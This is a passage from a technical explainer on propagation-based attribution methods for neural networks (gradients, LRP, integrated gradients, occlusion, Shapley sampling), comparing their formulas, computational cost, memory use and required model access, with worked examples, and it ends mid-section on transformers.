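# Propagation-based attribution methods: speed, white-box access and noise

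## What are propagation-based attribution methods?

Propagation-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by sending a signal backwards from it, layer by layer, until every input has a score for its share in the result. For a classifier that has labelled a photograph "fireboat", the inputs are pixels and the scores form a heatmap over the picture. For a language model, the inputs are tokens, which are the words and word fragments that make up its text. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from image classifiers. They also work on units inside a network, and *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of research on the inner structure of networks, lists several uses in large language models, including searching for where a model stores a particular fact.

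A network takes an input x with components x₁, x₂ and so on, and produces several output scores. An attribution method takes one of those scores, f(x), and returns a number Rᵢ for each component xᵢ, meant to be the contribution of xᵢ to f(x). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task this way and calls the full set of numbers an attribution map.

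A prediction is one number and an image has thousands of pixels, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the number into pixel contributions, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Each method needs a further principle to choose among them, and different methods use different principles. There is also no known correct map to check the result against. When a map looks wrong, the network may have relied on the wrong pixels or the method may have described the network badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) found no empirical test that could separate the two cases.

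### Passes, logits and gradients

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds the products and a learned constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In image classifiers, that function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. A forward pass is one run of the whole computation, from input to output.

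The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, or for each candidate next token in a language model. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods commonly explain the logit rather than the probability, since the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for generating artificial images that maximise the score of a class. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less distinct.

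A derivative measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all inputs. Since a network is a composition of simple functions, the chain rule gives each derivative by multiplying the derivatives of the steps along each path from that input to the output, then adding up the products. A backward pass does this calculation starting from the output and reuses intermediate results, so a single pass yields the derivatives for every input. Training uses the same calculation to find the derivatives of the model's error with respect to its weights. Deep-learning libraries therefore already have the necessary code, which is why *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), a paper describing a software package for attribution methods, ranks gradient methods as the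 fastest and most straightforward.

Some propagation-based methods compute true derivatives by applying the chain rule unchanged. Others change the rule for passing the signal through a layer, for instance by rescaling the signal, so their results are not true derivatives. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) separates the two groups.

### Five methods in formulas

The plain gradient is the oldest and simplest of the five:

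Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input x

Simonyan and colleagues justified using derivatives by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the network's derivatives at that image. For their heatmaps, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, in colour images, the largest value among the three colour channels. Taking the absolute value makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

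A one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows a more serious weakness. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the function's only input gets a score of zero, even though increasing x from 0 raised the output.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

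Shrikumar and colleagues proposed gradient × input in 2016 to make the maps sharper. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, describes the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model, so some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. Ancona and colleagues offer a better justification. Suppose a formula predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B, and the person puts 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into B. But A accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000 and B for only 10,000. The gradient correctly ranks B higher for the effect of a further change, while gradient × input correctly ranks A higher for its contribution to the present total.

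Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output score as a quantity to distribute. The explained output starts with a relevance equal to its own score, and all other outputs start with zero. Each unit j then passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the units i that feed it. Under the epsilon rule, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

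where zᵢⱼ is the activation of i times the weight from i to j, and zⱼ is the sum of all such terms plus the bias of j. A unit that supplied a third of the total thus gets a third of the relevance. The small constant ε keeps the fraction from exploding when zⱼ is close to zero. Where there is a bias, it absorbs a share, and that share never reaches the inputs.

Ancona and colleagues prove that, when ε is negligible, the epsilon rule of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, except that the ratio of output to input replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two methods give the same map in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, equals one half at zero, so the ratio grows without limit near zero, and in Ancona and colleagues' experiments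 the relevance was concentrated on a few inputs. The equivalence does not extend to LRP's other rules.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat regions by looking at more than one point. The user picks a reference input x′, called the baseline, that stands for the absence of information; for images it is often all black. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

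Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred points approximates the integral. In the flat example above, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the derivative is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

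Integrated gradients attributions depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1, because only x₂ has changed. The method's inventors argued that it is the only one among competing methods with certain desirable properties. Others found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved uniqueness from four other sets of properties. Those proofs hold within a stated class of methods, and users must still choose a baseline.

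SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues published in 2017, averages plain gradients over n copies of the input, each with its own random noise εₖ:

Rᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ)

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which the user sets. As n grows, the average approaches the exact gradient of a smoothed model whose output at x is the mean of f over noisy copies of x. Sarpong and Commey note that this holds only for signed gradients. Averaging absolute values, as some implementations do, produces a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

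### Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. The maps look cleaner, but the method cannot identify inputs that lower the score, which Wang and colleagues consider a clear drawback.

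DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), runs the network on both the actual input and a baseline, then divides the difference in output among the inputs according to how much each unit's activation changed between the two runs. Ancona and colleagues found that the results are usually close to those of integrated gradients, though DeepLIFT needs only a single step. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) lists DeepLIFT's standard rule as failing completeness. This is too sweeping, because Ancona and colleagues limit the failure to networks that multiply activations with one another.

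Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each channel in that layer is a coarse grid showing how strongly a visual pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get the channel's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map has only as many cells as the grid, so it looks smooth when stretched to the size of the picture.

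### Methods that alter the input

The alternative is to leave the network's internals alone, change the input and watch what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by occlusion: they covered part of an image and recorded how the classifier's output responded, then repeated this for other parts. The score of a patch is

R(patch) = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

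The patch may be a grey square, a single pixel at zero, or a word deleted from a sentence.

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many random parts of the image at once. It runs the network on many masked copies and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, also collects outputs for many altered copies, but then fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model's coefficients are the scores.

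Shapley-value sampling uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method starts from a baseline input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes when feature i is switched. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Inputs such as images have too many possible orders to compute them all, so the method uses a random sample.

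With all four, a user can say what the numbers mean before seeing any map. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) make this their main point against propagation methods. They argue that most of these methods don't start from a definition of importance and are validated only afterwards. They concede that altering inputs is less straightforward than it seems, since nobody can try every alteration and somebody has to choose representative ones. That choice affects the results. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same picture with patches of different sizes, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger patches. An image with a grey square may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop for that reason alone.

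### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)

f = 2A + B

At the input (2, 1), unit A has the value 3. The total for unit B is 2 − 3 = −1, so B is off and contributes nothing. The output is f = 6.

For gradient × input, the gradient flows back only through A. The derivative of f with respect to each input is 2, and multiplying by the inputs gives scores of (4, 2). LRP assigns all the relevance, 6, to A because B contributed nothing to the output. x₁ contributed two thirds of A's total and x₂ one third, so the scores are again (4, 2).

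Occlusion sets one input to zero at a time and measures the drop in output. With x₁ at zero, A falls to 1, B stays off, and the output falls from 6 to 2, a drop of 4. With x₂ at zero, A falls from 3 to 2, which lowers the output by 2, but the total for B becomes 2 − 0 = 2, so B switches on and adds 2. The output stays at 6, so the occlusion scores are (4, 0).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 |
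| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 | about 2.15 | about 1.56 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 2 |
| LRP, epsilon rule (ε near 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 1 |

SmoothGrad departs from the plain gradient because roughly 15 per cent of the noisy copies land where B is on. The Shapley value falls between occlusion and gradient × input for x₂ because it averages two orders: x₂ adds 2 points if it enters before x₁ and nothing if it enters after. (The example also corrects a small point in Sarpong and Commey, who say that gradient × input satisfies completeness only for linear models. Here the scores sum to 6 and the model is not linear. The same holds for any ReLU network without biases.)

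x₂ supplies 2 of the 6 points that the network computed at this input, yet removing it would leave the output unchanged. Gradient × input and LRP break down the computation that took place, in which B played no part, while occlusion compares that computation with another in which B does play a part. Ancona and colleagues show that an input's occlusion score equals its value times the average derivative as that input alone moves from zero to its actual value. For x₂, the derivative is −1 over the first two thirds of that range, while B is on, and 2 over the last third, so the average is zero. Gradient × input uses only the derivative at the input's actual value, which is 2. In a linear model the derivative never changes, so all the methods in the table except the plain gradient and SmoothGrad would agree.

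A disagreement between the two families is therefore not by itself evidence that one of them has failed. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that a disagreement is informative about the model only when both methods share the same baseline, path and way of removing features. That is right as far as it goes, but it can become an excuse for ignoring how people read heatmaps. People tend to read a score, such as the 2 for x₂, as a forecast of what deleting the feature would do, which is an error.

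### Speed, access and noise

The main advantage of propagation-based methods is speed. Occlusion needs a new forward pass for every part of the input it covers, whereas the number of passes in a propagation-based method does not grow with the number of inputs. But a backward pass needs the model's weights and activations, so the user must have white-box access. Occlusion and related methods need only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Singh and colleagues write that the faster run-time comes with a weaker relationship between the scores and actual variations in the output, and that methods which report both positive and negative evidence tend to produce high-frequency noise.

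"Noise" in this literature covers at least three different complaints, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Graininess is a property of a single heatmap. Neighbouring pixels get very different scores, so the map looks like static. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* calls the plain-gradient heatmap "a little grainy" next to one made by masking regions. Ancona and colleagues saw higher local variance in all their gradient-based maps for a large image classifier than in their occlusion maps.

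Instability is a large difference between the maps of two nearly identical inputs. The usual formal requirement for stability is that the distance between the maps be at most some constant L times the distance between the inputs. The small network above violates this requirement. At (2, 0.66), unit B is just on, and gradient × input gives (6, −0.66). At (2, 0.67), unit B is just off, and the scores are (4, 1.34). The output is 5.34 at both points, but the score for x₂ changes from negative to positive.

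Scores are unfaithful when they do not match what the model uses, according to some stated test. This is the most serious of the three problems and the hardest to see. The unstable scores just given are exact products of the input and the model's true derivative on either side of the switch, so the method correctly reflects a jump in the network's own behavior. A map can also be clean and stable but unfaithful. For example, a procedure that traced the outlines of objects in every photograph, regardless of the network, would produce clean maps that hardly changed from one photograph to a near-copy, but they would contain no information about the network.

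## How much computation do they save?

Computing a plain gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, whether the network has ten inputs or a million. This saves a great deal of computation over occlusion when every pixel needs a score. The saving is much smaller when a method needs many gradients, or when the user wants scores for only a few dozen regions or sentences.

### Why one backward pass covers every input

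By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole network is the product of the layers' derivative matrices, each with a row for every output of its layer and a column for every input. The multiplication can start from either end and gives the same result, but starting from the output end takes far less computation. Since f is a single number, the last layer's matrix has only one row, so each step multiplies a row by a matrix and produces another row. With 1,000 units in every layer, that takes a million multiplications per step. Starting from the input end, each step multiplies two full matrices, which takes a billion.

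The backward pass is an example of reverse-mode differentiation, which works from the output back to the inputs. Each run gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input. Forward-mode differentiation follows the effect of one input through the layers, so each run gives the derivatives of every output with respect to that input alone. An image classifier takes many pixels as input and usually has one score to explain, so reverse mode needs one run where forward mode would need one for each pixel.

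Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that the saving applies to any function built from the four arithmetic operations. Computing the value and all the partial derivatives takes at most a constant multiple of the operations needed for the value alone. Suppose the forward pass computes c = a · b, and the backward pass reaches c with a signal s. The backward pass must add s · b to the signal at a, and s · a to the signal at b, which takes two multiplications and two additions. Together with the original multiplication, that makes five operations. A division also becomes five operations, and an addition becomes three. The total is therefore at most five times the original count, however many inputs the function has.

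Methods that change the backward rules also save this computation because, as Alber explains in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), they still map the signal backwards one component at a time, as a gradient computation does.

### Counting operations in a linear layer

For real networks the factor is well below five. Take a linear layer with n inputs and m outputs. The forward pass multiplies each of the nm weights by an input and adds up the products, which takes about 2nm operations. To send the signal back to the inputs, the backward pass multiplies each weight by the signal at its output and adds up the products, which takes about 2nm more. An attribution map requires only these two passes, so it takes about 4nm operations, as many as two forward passes.

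Training also requires the derivative for each weight, which is the signal at the weight's output times the activation at its input. Computing and summing these products over the training examples takes a further 2nm operations, so a training step takes 6nm, three times as many as a forward pass. Most of the arithmetic in most networks is in linear layers, so the same ratios hold roughly for the whole network.

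*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common estimate of 2PT operations per forward pass for a language model with P parameters processing T tokens. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens, 32 trillion to compute a gradient map for them, and 48 trillion for a training step. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between pairs of tokens, which add noticeably to the computation for long texts.

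Users only get this reduction in computation if they tell the software not to compute weight gradients, which also take up memory. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) reports that memory use peaked at 13.8 GB when gradients were used to score the weights of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone take about 6 GB, and a gradient for every weight would take about another 6 GB.

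### Passes per map

The table below assumes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which patch-based methods cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It counts a backward pass as one forward pass.

| Method | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | none | 1 | 1, modified | about 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
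| SmoothGrad | 50 samples | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Occlusion | 196 patches | 197 | 0 | 197 |
| RISE | 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Shapley sampling | 50 orders of 196 patches | about 9,800 | 0 | about 9,800 |

The plain gradient and LRP need about one hundredth of the computation that occlusion does. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad need about half, and even that saving depends on the patch size. With patches 32 pixels wide, the image has 49 patches, so occlusion takes 50 forward passes, which is half the computation of integrated gradients. Alber groups integrated gradients with occlusion and LIME because all three call the model repeatedly with altered inputs.

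The Saving depends on the resolution of the map. A gradient map gives a value for each of the 50,176 pixels with no extra computation, whereas occluding one pixel at a time takes 50,177 forward passes, about 25,000 times as much computation as a gradient. Singh and colleagues put this at several hours per image. That figure reflects slow hardware as well as the method, because three hours would mean fewer than five passes a second. At 1,000 passes a second, it would take less than a minute.

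Published run counts can be misleading. Alber gives 32 evaluations for integrated gradients, 1,000 for LIME and 3,136 for occlusion. The 32 evaluations are gradient computations, equivalent to 64 forward passes. The occlusion figure would be right for patches 4 pixels wide, but the code printed beside it uses patches 8 pixels wide, which require 784 evaluations.

### Measured times on language models

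In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews that the models had to label positive or negative in one word. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. Value Zeroing, one of the slower methods in the comparison, blanks out the internal representation of one token at a time and measures the effect. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second, smaller language model.

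| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, seconds per review | Mistral-7B, seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Attention weights are the numbers that set how much each token in a language model draws on the others. Reading them takes one forward pass and no backward pass, so the top row roughly gives the time for one forward pass. On the Llama model, the times match the number of passes very closely. The plain gradient takes twice as long as the top row. DeepLIFT takes three times as long, which is expected because it needs forward passes for the input and the baseline and one backward pass. The match is looser on Mistral, where the gradient takes 2.5 times as long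 as a forward pass and DeepLIFT more than four times as long.

On Llama, Value Zeroing took about 72 times as long as the plain gradient, but only 7 times as long as integrated gradients. ReAGent would have taken longer if Huang and Chan had not cut its number of probing steps to keep the experiment feasible. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues excluded KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, from their tests on large language models because it required too much computation.

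Propagation saves even more computation when internal units also need scores. A backward pass goes through every layer on its way to the input, so it also yields scores for the units in those layers. A method based on alterations has to intervene on each layer separately, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of units or groups of units tested. Achtibat and colleagues call this increase exponential, which is too strong.

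### Memory

Propagation-based methods are fast, but they need more memory than a forward pass alone. A forward pass can discard each layer's activations once it has computed the next layer's. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and needs the activations again, for instance to determine which ReLUs were on or, in LRP, how much each unit contributed to those in the next layer. The simple solution is to store all the activations, so memory use grows with the number of layers N.

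Checkpointing, which Chen and colleagues described for training in 2016, reduces that memory use but takes more time. In a model with N layers, the forward pass saves the activations only at every √N-th layer. The backward pass then works through the blocks of √N layers from last to first. For each block, it recomputes the activations from the nearest saved point, propagates the signal through the block and discards the activations. At any moment, memory holds about √N saved points and the activations of √N layers, which for an 80-layer model is roughly 18 layers' worth instead of 80. Each layer runs forward twice, so a map takes as much computation as three forward passes instead of two.

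Achtibat and colleagues, who adapted LRP to transformers (the type of network behind current language models), give the same count for their method, two forward passes and one backward pass. They write that memory then grows logarithmically with the number of layers, but their table lists √N, which is correct for a single extra forward pass. The documentation for the accompanying LXT software, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, lists the computation as constant with respect to the number of layers, but only the number of passes is constant, and each pass takes longer in a deeper model.

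Even with checkpointing, memory can limit these methods. Achtibat and colleagues compared their LRP method with altering one token at a time on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using four processors with 40 GB each. On the 70-billion-parameter model, altering tokens worked up to the full context of 4,096 tokens. LRP needed more than the 160 GB available, so its measurements on that model end before the full context.

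Most of this is due to the weights, which fill 140 GB at two bytes per parameter and leave 20 GB for everything else. The method also needs the attention weights, one number for each pair of tokens in each of a layer's 64 attention heads. At 4,096 tokens these take about 2 GB per layer, so a block of nine recomputed layers would use nearly all the remaining space. Achtibat and colleagues also could not use flash-attention, a common technique that saves memory by never storing the full table of attention weights.

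Coarser number formats reduce the memory needed. Huang and Chan ran gradient methods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a single 80 GB processor by storing each weight in 4 bits. Such compression may change the maps, and Achtibat and colleagues list its effect on attributions as an open question.

### Where the saving shrinks

Occlusion takes little computation when there are only a few parts to score. For a credit model with ten input variables, it takes eleven forward passes, compared with two for a gradient. If the model is small, either method takes a fraction of a second. Finding which of twenty retrieved documents led a language model to its answer takes 21 forward passes, rather than one per token. In general, occlusion over k parts takes less computation than integrated gradients with m steps whenever k is smaller than about 2m.

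Running many altered copies of an input in parallel takes less time, although the number of operations stays the same. The copies are independent, so a processor with spare capacity can run them in batches, and a user with several processors can divide the copies among them. Batching also speeds up integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In Huang and Chan's timings on Llama, 16 steps in batches of 8 took about 10 times as long as one gradient, rather than 16. Methods that use only forward passes can fit more copies into the same memory than gradient methods can, because they don't need to store activations.

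For language models, caching reduces the number of operations. Liu and colleagues start from the leave-one-out score of a sentence or paragraph, which is the drop in the log-probability of the model's response when that piece of the context is removed. Scoring C pieces this way takes C + 1 forward passes. A typical language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so removing the tenth sentence doesn't change how it processes the first nine. The model can store its intermediate results for those nine sentences (the "keys" and "values" of its attention layers) and reuse them. Averaged over all positions, this saves about half the computation, and the scores are identical apart from rounding errors.

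AttriBoT, the system Liu and colleagues built, adds approximations that save more computation. One approximation scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs. Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of five sentences each. Scoring every sentence directly takes the equivalent of 49 full-length passes. Scoring the ten paragraphs takes 9, and scoring the ten sentences in the best two, with the other paragraphs removed, takes another 1.8. The total is 10.8, about four and a half times less than scoring every sentence directly.

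Another approximation uses a smaller model from the same family to compute the probability of the large model's response with and without each piece. With an 8-billion-parameter model in place of a 70-billion one, the 10.8 passes take as much computation as about 1.2 passes of the large model, and caching brings that below one. A plain gradient on the large model takes the equivalent of two. A gradient would also take less computation on the small model, so leave-one-out is not necessarily faster when both methods use the same model. But the substitution reduces the computation enough that speed alone is a weak reason to choose a gradient.

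Liu and colleagues report speedups of more than 300 times over plain leave-one-out when they combine these techniques. They checked the assumptions on questions that require reading several documents. Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of their sentence scores, and a small model that discarded half of the pieces kept 90 per cent of the ones that mattered most to the large model. The other 10 per cent are missed because the large model never scores the discarded pieces. Liu and colleagues used exact leave-one-out as the standard, so their comparison measures how well the shortcuts reproduce its scores, not whether leave-one-out is the right measure of importance.

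Training an explainer in advance shifts computation out of the explanation step. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a second network to estimate all of an input's Shapley values in a single forward pass. Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem: they are the scores whose sums best match the model's output across subsets of the features, under a particular weighting of the subsets. The explainer learns by reducing that mismatch over many inputs and subsets, so training doesn't require exact Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues found the explainer orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each input, on both tabular and image data.

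At that speed, an explainer of similar size to the model can use less computation per map than even the plain gradient, but it has to be trained first. If training took as much computation as 100 million forward passes, the explainer would have to produce around 10,000 maps to make up for it compared with the Shapley sampling in the table above, and at least 100 million compared with a gradient at two passes per map. The explainer also works for only one model, and a new version of the model generally requires new training. It makes most sense when the model is fixed and very many of its predictions need explaining.

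### Explaining a whole answer

Each token in a language model's answer has its own logit, so explaining them all takes one backward pass per token. Huang and Chan measured 0.63 seconds for one gradient on Llama. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes about two minutes. Sharing one forward pass among all 200 tokens would roughly halve that.

With alterations, the number of passes grows with the number of context pieces rather than the number of answer tokens. A single forward pass over the context and the finished answer gives the probability of every answer token, so deleting one sentence and running the model once shows how that deletion affects all 200. With twenty sentences of context, the full table of sentences against answer tokens takes 21 forward passes, or around 7 seconds at the same speed. A backward pass instead covers all inputs for one output, as in the earlier contrast between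 forward and reverse mode, so gradients lose their advantage when the answer has more tokens than the context has pieces.

If the user only wants to know what influenced the answer as a whole, one backward pass is enough. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the pass can start from all the answer tokens at once. Achtibat and colleagues did this for multi-token answers, and it also works for LRP. The resulting map doesn't show which part of the answer each input affected.

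Other kinds of output multiply the computation in the same way. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) used gradient × input to find which words matter when a language model's internal representations are used to predict recordings of brain activity. For one 2-billion-parameter model and a Harry Potter story, attribution took 35 minutes for next-word prediction and nearly 40 hours for the brain recordings, probably in large part because a recording covers many places in the brain and each is a separate output.

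## How much access to the model do they need?

A plain gradient requires much less access than LRP, although both come from a backward pass. The usual division into white-box and black-box methods hides this difference. *Attribution*, a documentation page for the TorchRay library of image attribution methods, calls a method white-box if it uses the network's structure and black-box if it does not. A footnote adds that the plain gradient is a borderline case, because a user who can obtain the gradient does not need to know what is inside the network.

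### A ladder of access

The table replaces the two categories with five levels, from least to most access. Each method appears at the first level that provides everything it needs.

| Level | What the user can do | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Send an input and read the answer or label | Comparing answers before and after removing part of the input |
| Output probabilities | Also read the probability or logit of a chosen output | Occlusion, leave-one-out, RISE, LIME, Shapley-value sampling, FastSHAP, ReAGent |
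| Input gradients | Also obtain derivatives of the output with respect to the input | Plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, extremal perturbations, LRP's epsilon rule in ReLU networks |
| Readable activations and weights | Also inspect values inside the network | Attention weights, Grad-CAM |
| Editable computation | Also change the forward or backward pass | Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LRP in general, Value Zeroing, activation patching |

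The level of access a method needs does not depend simply on whether it uses propagation or perturbation. Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations method alters the input, but it uses gradients to search for the mask with the greatest effect, so output probabilities are not enough. Value Zeroing and activation patching (which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input) also test the effects of alterations, but they make those alterations inside the model.

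For language models, the input gradient is taken with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens, because tokens are discrete symbols and the output has no derivative with respect to them. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, get one score per token either from the size of this gradient or by multiplying it with the embedding and adding up the components. A company could run the backward pass itself and return only the scores, without showing anyone the weights. Returning the full gradient would reveal more. For a linear model, for example, the gradient is the list of weights.

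Anyone with all of a model's weights and code can build an editable copy of it. For openly published models, the last two levels of access therefore require the same permission but different amounts of programming. The permissions differ when a company lets outsiders read activations but not change the program.

Some writers call Grad-CAM gray-box because it needs only the activations and gradients at the last convolutional layer, so everything before that layer can stay hidden. In many image networks, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow it. The gradient at each position of a channel is then the weight from that channel to the class, divided by the number of positions, so a user can compute Grad-CAM from the activations and one row of weights, without a backward pass. TorchRay lists the method as white-box, which is fair because the user still has to see inside the network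 at that layer.

### Why LRP needs more than the gradient

A request for a gradient returns one finished list of numbers. LRP needs different factors at some of the steps inside the backward pass, and a user cannot recover them from the finished list, because the chain rule has already multiplied and added everything together. In ReLU networks this doesn't matter for the epsilon rule, which gives the same map as gradient × input when ε is negligible. But many current language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU:

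SiLU(u) = u · σ(u)

where σ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. LRP needs the ratio of output to input, which is σ(u). A gradient uses the derivative, which is σ(u) + u · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)). At u = −2, the ratio is about 0.12 and the derivative about −0.09, so even the signs differ.

LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* works through the consequences for a standard block of a language model, which consists of a linear layer, a SiLU and another linear layer. With one output z and no biases, the block computes

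uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ

hᵢ = SiLU(uᵢ)

z = Σᵢ vᵢ · hᵢ

Starting from a relevance of z at the output, the epsilon rule with ε close to zero gives hidden unit i

R(hᵢ) = (vᵢ · hᵢ / z) · z = vᵢ · hᵢ

LRP passes relevance through the SiLU unchanged, so R(uᵢ) = R(hᵢ). Applying the epsilon rule again at the first layer gives

R(xⱼ) = Σᵢ (wᵢⱼ · xⱼ / uᵢ) · vᵢ · hᵢ = xⱼ · Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · (hᵢ / uᵢ) · vᵢ

Gradient × input has the same form, with the derivative SiLU′(uᵢ) in place of hᵢ / uᵢ. Existing software for gradients handles the rest of the formula.

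The choice of factor changes the scores noticeably in the small network from the worked example if SiLU replaces ReLU. The network is then A = SiLU(x₁ + x₂), B = SiLU(x₁ − 3x₂) and f = 2A + B, and at the input (2, 1), f is about 5.45. The ratios are 0.95 for A and 0.27 for B, and LRP gives scores of about (4.35, 1.10), which add up to f. The derivatives are 1.09 and 0.07, so gradient × input gives (4.50, 1.96), which add up to 6.46 rather than 5.45.

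There are two ways to put the ratio into the backward pass. LXT's page defines a custom SiLU that computes the usual output but returns the ratio where the derivative would go. (Its sample code fails as printed, because the forward function returns a variable that it never defines.) Arras and colleagues rewrite the forward computation instead:

h = u · [SiLU(u) / u], with the bracket detached

Detaching a value in PyTorch, a deep-learning framework, makes the backward pass treat that value as a constant. The output is still SiLU(u), but its derivative with respect to u is now the constant in the bracket. In the gradient form, the divisions by each unit's total cancel, so the linear layers no longer need the constant ε, which slightly distorts the scores.

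### Products, normalisation and softmax

Transformers also multiply activations by one another. An attention layer, for example, multiplies attention weights by value vectors, which carry the information that tokens pass on, and both depend on the input. Suppose c = a · b and the gradient at c is g, so the relevance of c is R(c) = c · g. Backpropagation passes b · g to a, and multiplying this by a gives a · b · g, which is all of c's relevance. b receives the same amount, so gradient × input doubles the total relevance at every such product.

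AttnLRP, the version of LRP that Achtibat and colleagues designed for transformers, splits the relevance equally:

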